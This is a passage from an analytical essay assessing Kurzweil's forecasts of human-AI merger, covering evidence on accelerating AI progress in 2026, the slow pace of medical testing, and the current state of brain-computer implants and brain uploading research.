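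That interest could also explain the whole pattern. A person who loves new technology may watch more science fiction, read more science news and approve of uploading, without any of these causing the others. Brewer and Cuddy acknowledge that their survey can't establish what causes what. They reasonably think it may seem implausible for views on uploading to determine what people watch, but a general enthusiasm for technology could easily be strong enough to do so.

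Stories could push people toward a technology or away from it. Brewer and Cuddy cite the film scholar David Kirby, who argues that frightening films can create excitement about a technology by showing it working. *The Lawnmower Man* (1992) was a horror film about virtual reality, yet it helped generate enthusiasm for developing the real thing. *Socio-technical context for insertable devices* argues nearly the opposite about implants. Films often show governments or villains hiding tracking chips in people, which may have led audiences to misunderstand and distrust real devices. Both effects could occur at once and partly cancel out, and a survey that only asks how much science fiction people watch would not detect this.

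Experiments are better at separating cause from effect. Brewer and Cuddy describe one from 2008, in which Bilandzic and Busselle showed people television from particular genres, including science fiction. Viewers who are easily absorbed in stories were more likely to become absorbed in what they watched, and this absorption sometimes but not always went with attitudes that fitted the genre. Because absorption depends partly on the viewer, this result doesn't show that the programs changed anyone's mind. The experiment also didn't concern merger.

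In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) call for researchers to simulate future technologies and measure how people behave in different versions of the future. They suspect that many scientists avoid such work because people's reactions to a simulation may not match what they would do in real life. This is a serious problem for research on implants, since volunteers can't try one for a few hours. Stories are easier to test. Brewer and Cuddy suggest comparing benign portrayals with menacing ones, and researchers could do that by randomly assigning people to watch "San Junipero" or "Black Museum", then asking both groups about uploading some months later. However, researchers would learn little from a single viewing about how growing up with the Borg affects people's views.

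## Whether progress is accelerating as the forecasts require

Kurzweil's dates for merger require both AI and medicine to speed up. AI has to reach human level by 2029, and medicine has to find a way to connect it to people's brains in the 2030s. He thinks his law of accelerating returns applies to both, because he regards medicine as an information technology now that scientists can read genomes. If AI accelerates and medicine doesn't, people could face superintelligence years before they can merge with it.

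### Exponentials, S-curves and milestones

The physicist Theodore Modis, who studies how growth levels off, argues that Kurzweil mistakes the early part of an S-curve for an exponential. Bacteria in a dish double at regular intervals until they run short of food, and Modis expects every technology to meet some limit too. The mistake is easy to make because the two curves are nearly identical at first. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 2ᵗ after t years, while one that starts the same way but follows an S-curve with a limit of 1,000 reaches 1,000/(1 + 999/2ᵗ).

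| Years | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 943 |

After four years the two differ by about 1.5%, far less than the usual scatter in data on technology, but ten years later one is 17 times the other.

But a limit matters to Kurzweil's forecast only if technology reaches it before 2045. Raising the ceiling in the example from 1,000 to a million delays the flattening by about ten years, and nobody can tell how high the ceiling is from the early part of the curve. AI doesn't seem to have reached its ceiling yet. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, drew that conclusion from figures that OpenAI published in November on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. The figures are good evidence that the flattening hasn't begun, but they don't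 show how much growth is left.

Modis's stronger objection to the milestones Kurzweil uses as evidence that history itself is accelerating is that people remember recent events in more detail than distant ones. Suppose a historian lists one great event from a year ago, one from 10 years ago, one from 100 and one from 1,000. The gaps are 9, 90 and 900 years, always nine-tenths of the age of the earlier event, so they fall on a straight line on Kurzweil's chart. A Roman historian with the same habits would have drawn the same line, ending in ancient Rome. Kurzweil's fifteen lists don't remove this bias, because people wrote all of them from the viewpoint of the present. Modis had also gathered most of them himself, and one was his own combination of the others.

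In 2021 Modis added that, if the exponential trend had held, the previous twenty years should have produced about five milestones as important as the transistor or the discovery of DNA's structure, but he could find none. Others might count the smartphone or the language model. That disagreement supports his complaint about the method but weakens his finding that there were none.

Kevin Kelly argued in "The Singularity Is Always Near" that an exponential curve has the same shape everywhere, so the steep part seems to lie just ahead whatever the date. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, answered that his metaphor refers to the edge of a black hole, where densities are finite but large enough to make it difficult to see past. This is a fair reply, but his date for the singularity then depends on how much machine intelligence he considers enough, which the curve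 doesn't determine.

### The complexity brake

Microsoft cofounder Paul Allen, who funded a large brain research institute, thought the obstacle was software. In "The Singularity Isn't Near" (2011), he and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that faster computers alone would not produce human-level AI. To get the software, people would have to understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch, and Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out the argument in steps.

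They expected a "complexity brake" to slow the study of the brain, since scientists who look deeper into a natural system usually need more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories. In a passage that *The Complexity Brake* quotes, they contrasted the brain with a computer, whose memory has billions of identical transistors. They thought evolution had refined each circuit of the brain individually, so that understanding it "is getting harder as we learn more".

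In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had apparently not read his 2005 book. His main answer was that the genome is too small to hold a separate design for every circuit in the brain. He estimated that the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, about half of which concern the brain. The brain has around 100 trillion connections, so storing even one byte for each would take four million times the space of that half. He concluded that the brain must repeat a limited number of patterns.

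This answers the claim that evolution refined every circuit well, but a short recipe can produce something very hard to understand. Scientists have had a nearly complete human genome since 2003, and they still can't work out from it how a person recognizes a face. In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, the transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon (2011) gave a different reply, pointing out that people can scan and simulate systems without understanding them.

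Engineers built capable AI without first explaining the brain, so the complexity brake has done little to slow them. It is a bigger problem for merging humans and machines, because adding to a person's thoughts requires working with the existing brain.

### How Kurzweil's forecasts have fared

Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) lists many forecasts for 2009 and 2019. In 2010 he graded the 2009 forecasts himself. He counted 147 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong, so he claimed a success rate of 86%.

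In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, divided the forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and had nine volunteers rate them on a scale from true to false. Their 531 judgments were split about evenly between right and wrong. In 2020 he did the same with 105 statements about 2019. This time 34 volunteers made 3,078 judgments, and more than half were an outright "false". The later assessment is more reliable because about 29 people judged each statement, compared with three in the earlier one.

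Part of the difference between Kurzweil's score and Armstrong's comes from how generously one reads a forecast. Kurzweil predicted that a supercomputer would perform 20 million billion calculations per second by 2009. When a journalist pointed out that nobody had built one, he replied that Google's computers together qualified. Some of his misses were only a few years early. He expected people to be forming relationships with artificial companions and teachers by 2019, which became common a few years later.

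His forecasts about the body have been much less accurate. He expected life expectancy to exceed 100 by 2019, but that year it was 78.8 in the United States and about 73 worldwide. He also expected medicine to be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year by about 2011. American life expectancy rose by only about four months over the next thirteen years, from 78.7 in 2011 to 79.0 in 2024. The pandemic and drug overdoses lowered it for part of that time, but even without them it would have fallen far short of his forecast.

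Kurzweil's forecast that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029 looks much better. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges hold five-minute text conversations with a person and a machine at once. The judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a particular character. Kurzweil's bet with Mitch Kapor, which runs to the end of 2029, sets a stricter test. Three judges each interview every candidate for two hours, and the machine has to fool at least two of them.

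Kurzweil also expected machines to far exceed the best humans in most fields by then. This no longer seems bold in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Demis Hassabis's October estimate puts artificial general intelligence in late 2028 or 2029. Kurzweil's date seemed early in 1999, but it is now close to the middle of expert opinion inside the industry, and some forecasters consider it late.

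### What researchers measured in 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, affect the company's research. It tracks how much researchers used agents, how researchers spent their time, and how many experiments they ran. The most useful figures are estimates of how often agents finished a task without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

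*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI still considers humans central to the work, although some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of AI a day. The agents' success rates may understate their improvement, since researchers probably give them harder tasks as they come to trust them.

Ramez Naam, a writer on technology, thinks the same figures show that popular forecasts are badly wrong. Many of these forecasts extrapolate from the evaluation group METR's estimates of the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* reported that this length was doubling about every three and a half months, compared with an earlier estimate of seven. That raises growth from about threefold to tenfold a year. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculated that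 the trend implied tasks of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate by September, 133 times the roughly 12 minutes that OpenAI's internal data supported. He attributes the gap to benchmarks made of tidy tasks that a computer can grade, whereas real work is messy.

Naam's comparison is fair, but his 12-minute figure depends heavily on requiring 80% success. At a success rate near 50%, the same OpenAI data give two to four hours. An agent that fails half the time is still very useful to a researcher who can check its answers quickly, though much less so to a company that wants to leave agents alone for weeks. His figures are therefore stronger evidence against full automation than against a speed-up.

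OpenAI also published a record of how well its models predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), regards this as the simplest way to follow progress, because most of a model's abilities come from learning to predict. The measure, log-perplexity, is lower when the model gives higher probability to the text that comes next. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and a model that scored about 0.76 began producing major results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct next piece of text rose from 37% to 47%.

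*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the scores of these models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code. The score fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at scores between 0.70 and 0.68. A model maker starting at 0.76 would reach that range in about three years at the old pace, or in five or six months at the new one.

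The sudden bend may simply reflect OpenAI catching up. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that the company had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its March model brought two years of research into use at once. OpenAI's history offers some support for this, as progress slowed after an earlier steep stretch, when the score dropped by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out within about a year of each other.

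Prediction is also only part of what makes a model capable. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's falling curve in December. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he notes that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Broader indexes of ability show no matching bend in 2026. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

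The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, draws the boldest conclusions from the year's evidence. It starts from METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) infers that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. (Two to the power 0.8 is about 1.7, and the same calculation turns METR's range into 1.2 to 2.4.) The group then extended several trends, most of which led to an AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff between mid-2027 and mid-2028. It now expects this in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, and gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

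These methods agree partly because they share evidence. Some use researchers' own reports of how much AI helps, which can mislead. In a METR test in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. Today's tools are far better, so the slowdown is out of date, but people may still misjudge their own speed. The forecasting group also changed its forecast sharply because of one report, and another report could reverse that change. Its previous forecast was less than three months old, and even the most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November.

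### Whether the speed-up feeds itself

AI progress has clearly accelerated on several measures, but it is less clear whether they reflect a single acceleration. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time companies introduced models that reason at length before answering. Progress on the fourth, a test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, fitted one straight line throughout. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, reports that OpenAI's pace roughly doubled once, in 2024, and Anthropic's once, in late 2025. The pseudonymous writer suspects that both companies gained from the same new training method at different times, which would be a one-time increase rather than the start of runaway progress.

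Naam had shown earlier, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, how the gains from self-improvement could shrink. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design one about 41% more intelligent than itself. That AI could design one about 19% more intelligent again, and the series would level off at twice the first AI's intelligence. On a logarithmic scale each gain is half the last, which is Good's process with r at 0.5. Nobody knows whether the square is the right power. The example also assumes a fixed supply of computers, but companies keep buying more.

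Tom Davidson, who studies the possibility of an intelligence explosion, breaks the loop into three links. Better AI does more research work, the extra work has to yield more effective research, and that research has to produce better AI. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks the first link has proved much stronger than he expected. He is less sure of the second, because researchers also need computers to run experiments. A twofold speed-up without a shortage of computers rules out the most pessimistic views, but a shortage could still come later. He concludes that full automation of AI research is closer than he thought, and that an explosion afterward is somewhat more likely but "far from inevitable".

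The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman is more skeptical. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he compares self-improving AI with the effort to create life from ordinary chemicals. After seventy years, chemists can make many of the parts but can't make them sustain one another. He likewise sees no sign that AI can keep improving without people directing it, or invent new concepts as Einstein did. OpenAI's figures support him about the present, since its agents still need people. But the agents needed people noticeably less in October than in March, and chemists can't report similar progress toward making life.

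### The slower pace of medicine

The tools of biology have improved about as fast as Kurzweil's law would suggest. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $95 million in 2001 to about $500 in 2022, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, a steeper fall than in the cost of computing. New treatments have not arrived any faster. Jack Scannell and colleagues found in 2012 that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, a total fall of about 80-fold. They named the pattern Eroom's law, after Moore's law, with "Moore" spelled backward. Larger budgets have kept the number of new drugs per year roughly level, with US regulators approving 53 in 1996 and 50 in 2024.

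Testing takes up most of the time needed to develop a medical treatment. An industry study covering 2011 to 2020 found that successful drugs took an average of 10.5 years to get from their first human trial to approval, and that fewer than 8% of the drugs that entered trials succeeded. AI could improve these odds by choosing better candidates, and it could speed up paperwork and the search for volunteers. But doctors can't know whether an implant still works safely after five years until patients have had it for that long, and adding more patients doesn't shorten the wait.

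Covid-19 showed how fast testing can go in an emergency. Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine two days after scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. US regulators authorized it that December, after a trial with about 30,000 people. Governments had paid for factories in advance, and the disease was spreading so quickly that the trial soon had enough infections to compare the vaccine with a placebo. Even so, testing and manufacturing took more than 100 times as long as design.

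Deep brain stimulation, which sends pulses through implanted electrodes, is a closer comparison. Surgeons in France began treating tremor with it in 1987, and US regulators approved it for tremor in 1997 and for Parkinson's disease in 2002. These patients had a serious illness, which justified some risk. Healthy people have more to lose from an operation, so regulators would probably ask for stronger evidence of safety before approving an implant for them.

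Even if implants were approved, surgeons could fit them only slowly. If 4,000 American neurosurgeons each fitted one every working day, or 250 a year, they would reach a million people a year and need more than 250 years to reach every adult in the country. Surgical robots could shorten this greatly, and Kurzweil's nanobots would avoid surgery. By contrast, a company can copy a better AI model to its data centers in hours.

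Kurzweil expects simulated patients to replace much human testing, so that researchers could try a treatment on a million of them in days. This could save years for drugs whose effects scientists already understand well. But for a new kind of brain device, researchers would first have to check the simulation against real brains that have had the device for a long time, and there wouldn't be any yet.

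If an AI better than any human expert finished a perfect design for an interface at the start of 2028, as the AI Futures Project thinks quite possible, the first healthy customers could have it by the end of that year at the speed of the Covid vaccine. At the speed of deep brain stimulation, they would get it in 2038 if it matched the tremor treatment, or 2043 if it matched the Parkinson's treatment. All of these dates fall before Kurzweil's 2045, so merger could still happen on his timetable. But at the slower speeds, machines would have been ahead of people for ten or fifteen years before most people had any chance to merge with them.

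That would be too late for people who want to merge for protection. Relying on outside tools, the mildest kind of merger, doesn't have the same delay, because anyone with a phone can use a new model the day it comes out. The gap would shrink if superintelligence took longer to arrive than these forecasters expect.

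## Whether a brain can be linked to a computer or copied into one

Surgeons have linked the brains of a few dozen people to computers, and some of those people now use the link for most of the day. Nearly all the information travels from the brain to the computer. The merger Kurzweil describes would also require a great deal of information to travel from the computer to the brain, and uploading would require a complete working model of a brain. Today's implants are therefore better evidence that engineers can help paralyzed people than that anyone can merge with AI.

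### From electrode to cursor

A neuron signals by firing a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a thousandth of a second. A nearby electrode detects the spike as a tiny change in voltage. Most implants for controlling computers record from the motor cortex, the part of the brain that produces the signals that control movement. The motor cortex still produces these signals in many people whose nerves no longer carry them to the muscles.

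Engineers call the software that interprets the spikes a decoder. A simple one adds up the activity of every neuron it can detect:

v = w₁(r₁ − b₁) + w₂(r₂ − b₂) + …

Here v is the cursor's speed to the right, r is a neuron's current firing rate, b is its usual rate, and w is the weight the decoder gives it. Suppose a neuron usually fires 20 times a second and has a weight of 0.2 centimeters per second for each extra spike per second. If its rate rises to 35 when the user tries to move right, it adds 3 centimeters per second to the cursor's speed. A second sum with different weights controls vertical movement. To find the weights, engineers ask the user to imagine following a moving dot, then fit the formula to the recorded firing rates. They have to repeat this from time to time because electrodes shift and neurons drop out of range. Newer decoders compute the cursor's movement with a neural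 network instead of the formula.

Decoding speech takes more steps. Electrodes record from the brain area that controls the lips, tongue, jaw and larynx, and a neural network estimates many times a second which of about 40 English speech sounds the person is trying to make. A language model then selects the most likely words, using the rest of the sentence to distinguish, for example, "ice cream" from "I scream".

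Both methods require the user to try to use a part of the body, or at least to imagine using it. Neither gives a computer access to the user's memories or opinions.

### Who has an implant in late 2026

Several companies are testing implants, and they have made different compromises between getting close to neurons and leaving the brain alone.

| Device | Where the electrodes are | Position in early December 2026 |
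|---|---|---|
| Neuralink N1 | On 64 threads inside the cortex | More than 30 people; permission for a pivotal trial |
| Synchron Stentrode | In a vein beside the motor cortex | 15 people; enrollment paused |
| Paradromics Connexus | Inside the cortex | First long-term implant in June |
| Precision Neuroscience Layer 7 | On a thin film on the brain's surface | US clearance for up to 30 days' use |
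| Neuracle NEO | On the membrane around the brain | Approved for sale in China |

To fit Neuralink's device, a surgeon removes a circle of skull and a robot inserts the threads, each thinner than a hair. On November 25, four days after Forlini published her count of 26 users, the company said it had more than 30. It also announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would let it start a pivotal trial, which is meant to produce the evidence for approval. The trial is for people with ALS, a disease that gradually destroys the nerve cells that control movement. Silverman points out in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the FDA has allowed Neuralink to test the implant but not to sell it. The company hasn't announced how many people will take part or how long the trial will last.

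Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, had his operation in January 2024. A swimming accident had paralyzed him from the neck down, and for eight years he had used a screen with a stick in his mouth, according to Ashlee Vance's profile of him in *LIFE*. Within weeks, most of the implant's threads slipped out of his brain. About 870 of the 1,024 electrodes lost contact, according to Live in the Future. Engineers rewrote the decoder to get more out of the remaining electrodes, and he then controlled the cursor better than before. Neuralink has since changed the surgery to keep the threads in place, but no one has had the implant for three years, so nobody knows how well it will work after ten.

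A doctor can implant Synchron's device without opening the skull, by passing a mesh tube carrying electrodes through the jugular vein until it rests in a large vein beside the motor cortex. Forlini thought Synchron might well reach the market first, but the company had already paused enrollment in the trial of its second version on November 12. The fault was in the lead that connects the electrodes to the electronics inside the body, according to 虎嗅网's *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026). The company had found no danger to patients, and the FDA hadn't asked it to stop.

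Electrodes placed in a vein avoid brain surgery but pick up a weaker signal, because they record through the vein's wall and can only go where there is a vein. 虎嗅网 describes an analysis of Synchron's first ten patients that found stronger signals in people whose electrodes covered more of the main motor area. The position of the vein limits that coverage, and better software can't recover signals that never reach the electrodes.

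Paradromics makes a fully implanted device that records from individual neurons. Its first long-term user, a woman in Michigan with motor neuron disease, now sends texts and makes phone calls with a synthetic voice, choosing her own words. In September, Paradromics reported that she had talked to her grandchildren by phone. Michigan Medicine, the hospital system that operated on her, will follow her for six years. The FDA cleared Precision Neuroscience's electrode film in 2025, but only to be implanted for up to 30 days, which suits surgeons mapping a brain more than people who want a permanent link.

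In March 2026, China became the first country to approve an implant of this kind for sale. Neuracle developed the device, NEO, with Tsinghua University. It has only eight electrodes, which rest on the brain's outer membrane. People with spinal injuries can use it to control an inflatable glove that helps them grasp objects. Another Chinese company, StairMed, is testing flexible threads inside the cortex, more like Neuralink's. In the United States, Chad Bouton, who runs the company Neuvotion, told Forlini that the FDA might clear an implant in the next three or four years.

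The safety record is encouraging but very short. None of Synchron's first ten patients died or became permanently more disabled because of the device during a year of follow-up. But even if the true risk were 26%, all ten patients would avoid these outcomes about one time in twenty (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, reviewed the published evidence and found reports of neurological and wound complications around the time of surgery. Tu advises against treating any design as generally safe because the patient groups are small and sometimes overlap, and long-term follow-up is incomplete.

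### How well implants read the brain

Researchers often measure cursor control by having people click on one square after another in a grid. With N squares, the score in bits per second is log₂(N − 1) × (correct clicks − wrong clicks) / seconds. On a grid of 900 squares, each correct click counts for about 9.8 bits. Arbaugh reached 8 bits per second with his implant in 2024, which on such a grid means about 49 correct clicks a minute with no errors. Neuralink's own engineers scored about 10 with an ordinary mouse, so an implant can almost match a healthy hand at this task.

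The best results for speech come from Casey Harrell, a man with ALS who has 256 electrodes in his motor cortex. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a study of his first two years with the device. He used it at home without researchers present, and it let him work full time. In about 3,800 hours he produced nearly two million words, at an average of 56 words a minute while speaking. The decoder got more than 99% of words right in formal tests, where he repeated sentences from a screen. In daily life he marked about 92% of his sentences as at least mostly correct. At six characters a word and one bit per character, 56 words a minute is 5.6 bits per second, a little over a third of the rate of ordinary conversation.

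Text also loses tone of voice and timing, so a team at the University of California, Davis, where Harrell had his operation, has trained a decoder that turns brain signals directly into sound. The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026) reports a delay of 10 milliseconds, too short for a listener to notice. When the team reanalyzed its recordings, listeners could understand 94% of the words. A trained singer who had lost her voice to ALS also managed a musical scale. Outside experts told the newspaper that the improved method still needs testing in real time, which is harder for software than processing a recording afterward.

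Imagined speech is harder to decode than attempted speech, and it produces similar but weaker patterns. The Stanford decoder for imagined sentences was up to 74% accurate with a vocabulary of 125,000 words, but it got 54% of words wrong for the participant with the worst results. A reader would rarely notice an error in Harrell's sentences, whereas someone with a 54% error rate would be better off with a letter board. The gap will probably narrow as companies add electrodes, though four participants are too few to estimate by how much.

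### Putting information into a brain

The N1 implant in Arbaugh's head only records brain activity, so the computer's output still reaches him through his eyes and ears, though Vance writes that he would have AI "fused right into his brain". Getting information into the brain matters more for a merger than recording from it. For a person's thoughts to include work done in the cloud, as Kurzweil expects, the results have to reach the brain in a form it can use.

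Sending signals from a computer to the brain works best where engineers can use a nerve that already carries the right kind of information. A cochlear implant turns sound into pulses on at most about two dozen electrodes, and many of its users can follow a conversation. In 2025 doctors reported on PRIMA, a chip with 378 light-sensitive pixels that is placed under the retina in people who have lost their central vision. Of the 32 people who completed a year with it, 27 could read letters again. In both cases the brain does most of the interpreting, because it already processes signals from the ear and eye.

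Signals sent straight to the cortex have carried much less information. Stimulating one point in the visual cortex usually makes the patient see a spot of light, but stimulating many points at once usually produces a blur. Michael Beauchamp and colleagues therefore tried tracing the outline of a letter from one electrode to the next. In 2020 they reported that a blind participant could recognize up to 86 shapes a minute. That would be under 7 bits per second if each shape were one of 26 equally likely letters, and the real rate was lower because there were fewer shapes to choose from.

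A few bits can still be useful. Nathan Copeland, who is paralyzed, controls a robotic arm through electrodes in his motor cortex. When researchers also stimulated the brain area that handles touch, so that he could feel the robot's fingers close on an object, the time he typically needed to pick it up and move it fell from 21 seconds to 10. Alexander reports in *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* that an implant from the German company CorTec stimulates a stroke patient's brain to help him recover movement and also lets him control a computer. That stimulation is a treatment, however, and carries no message.

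The closest anyone has come to improving thought itself is a memory experiment from 2018. Robert Hampson and colleagues recorded patterns in the hippocampus, a region that helps form memories, while patients with epilepsy did a memory task. The researchers then stimulated each patient with a pattern based on that person's own successful trials, and short-term recall improved by about a third. The device helped patients remember pictures they had seen but didn't give them new knowledge.

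The inability to write ideas into a brain is probably the most serious technical obstacle to merger. To read speech from a brain, engineers can record its activity while someone attempts a thousand known sentences, then use AI to find the patterns that match the words. A language model corrects many of the errors. To write a new idea, they would need to know what activity the idea would produce in that particular brain, and they have no recording of it. The pattern is likely to differ from person to person and to involve widely scattered neurons, while a pulse from one electrode excites a large group of neighboring ones. An implant might instead send a crude signal that the brain learns to interpret over months, as happens with cochlear implants, but nobody has tried this with abstract ideas.

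### Ten bits per second

Musk's case for implants rests on how slowly people send out information. Caltech neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister argue that the limit is more fundamental. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), they estimate that human behavior carries about 10 bits per second whatever the task. A very good typist types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, which comes to 10 bits per second by Shannon's estimate of one bit per letter. A champion who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded first memorizes its arrangement, which takes around five and a half seconds. Picking out one of about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements takes 65 bits, so the champion takes in about 12 bits per second. The fastest memorizers of shuffled cards reach about 18 bits per second.

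At that rate, 16 waking hours yield

10 × 16 × 3,600 = 576,000 bits,

or 72 kilobytes, less than a single photograph on most phones. Eighty years of such days would come to about two gigabytes. The senses, by contrast, take in information at something like a billion bits per second, so the brain throws away nearly all of it before a person acts on anything. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would get about 10 bits per second out of his own brain with a Neuralink implant, and suggest that he could use a telephone instead.

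Critics think the estimate leaves out most of what brains do. In *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025), Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that it ignores the constant adjustments people make to stand, walk or handle objects. As a crude calculation, a brain that independently set each of 100 muscles to one of four levels ten times a second would send out 2,000 bits per second. Real muscles work in groups, so the true figure is lower, but it could easily be well above 10. An implant might use some of that capacity to control a robotic body. It is less obvious that it could carry ideas any faster, since people don't use the part of the nervous system that controls posture to compose arguments.

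The bits a person conveys may also understate how much they are thinking. A chess player who thinks for ten minutes and then moves a knight has conveyed perhaps five bits, but may have pictured dozens of positions along the way. A device that could read those pictures would learn far more than the move. Zheng and Meister would answer that people consider the positions one at a time and not very quickly. That seems right about deliberate thinking, and the card memorizers support it, because they are slow at taking information in as well as at giving it out. Nobody has measured whether it is also true of all the half-formed associations behind a thought.

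If Zheng and Meister are roughly right, a faster channel would help disabled people enormously and healthy people very little. Someone who spells at one bit per second could communicate ten times faster, but a fast typist would gain almost nothing because their typing already nearly keeps up with their thinking.

People can achieve a lot with 10 bits per second when a machine does the rest. Ten bits are enough to choose one option out of 1,024, and each option could set off a month's work by AI agents. The limit is a bigger problem when people need to understand that work. If 1,000 agents each wrote 50 words a second, they would produce 180 million words in an hour, which a person reading four words a second would need about 17 months to get through without sleeping. A wider channel into the brain wouldn't shorten that unless something also sped up the reader. Kurzweil's plan would do so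 by having the extra layers of cortex read in the cloud, but then most of the understanding would take place there too.

### Ways to avoid opening the skull

Companies that hope to sell to healthy customers have a strong reason to avoid brain surgery. The best funded, Altman's Merge Labs, announced in January 2026 that it had raised $252 million from investors including OpenAI. It plans to connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes and to exchange signals with them by ultrasound, which passes through tissue much better than light does.

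Ultrasound can already detect some brain activity, because active neurons draw more blood. Researchers at the California Institute of Technology, including some who went on to found Merge Labs, used it to predict which of eight directions a monkey intended to move in. But blood flow takes a second or more to respond, which is far too slow for speech. Neurons could give a quicker and more specific signal if they made added proteins that changed the returning sound when they fired. This would require gene therapy in the brain, which is a serious procedure even without surgery. Bone also scatters ultrasound, and the clearest human recordings so far came from a man who had part of his skull replaced with a plastic window after an injury.

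*AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Subsense, a startup Kurzweil advises, wants to send nanoparticles into the brain through the nose. These particles are much simpler than Kurzweil's nanobots. They can't steer, compute or communicate with one another, so equipment outside the head would have to do all of that. Subsense still has to show that enough particles reach the right neurons in a person, that a device can tell their signals apart through the skull, and that the particles are either safe to leave in the brain for years or removable if they cause harm.

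Other researchers record brain activity without surgery. In 2023 Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas reconstructed the gist of stories that people were hearing or imagining in a brain scanner. They first needed about 16 hours of recordings from each person, and participants could defeat the decoder by thinking about something else. In 2025 a team at Meta decoded what 35 volunteers were typing from the magnetic fields of their brains, getting 32% of characters wrong on average and 19% for the best volunteers. The magnetic scanner weighs about half a ton and has to stand in a shielded room. Electrodes on the scalp, the only wearable equipment among these, gave an error rate of 67%.

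Better AI should lower all these error rates, as Dean Ball expects for his brain-reading earphones. But the weaker the signal, the more of the final sentence is a language model's guess. Someone using such a device might find its output fluent and persuasive without being sure it had read their mind at all.

### Scanning, mapping, modeling and running a brain

To upload a brain, someone would have to scan it in enough detail to see the connections between neurons, map which neuron connects to which, model how each one behaves, and run the model on a computer. Uploading doesn't require a channel into a living brain.

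Scientists have completed the first two steps for a fruit fly. In October 2024, a large collaboration called FlyWire published a map of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. A map of a male's brain and nerve cord together followed in 2025. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the female's map into a working model in which every neuron follows the same simple rule. Each neuron adds up its inputs, the total gradually fades, and the neuron fires if the total passes a threshold. Activating the model's sugar-tasting neurons also activated the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. About nine in ten of the predictions the team could check agreed with experiments on real flies.

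That result is remarkable for such a crude rule, and it makes the case for uploading stronger than it was ten years ago. But it concerned feeding and grooming, which depend on fairly direct paths from sense to movement. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected the model to a simulated body that walked, cleaned itself and ate. The brain model selected the movements, but separate software that wasn't based on the map calculated how to move the legs. The simulated fly also doesn't learn, and it has no memory of anything that happened to the fly whose brain was mapped.

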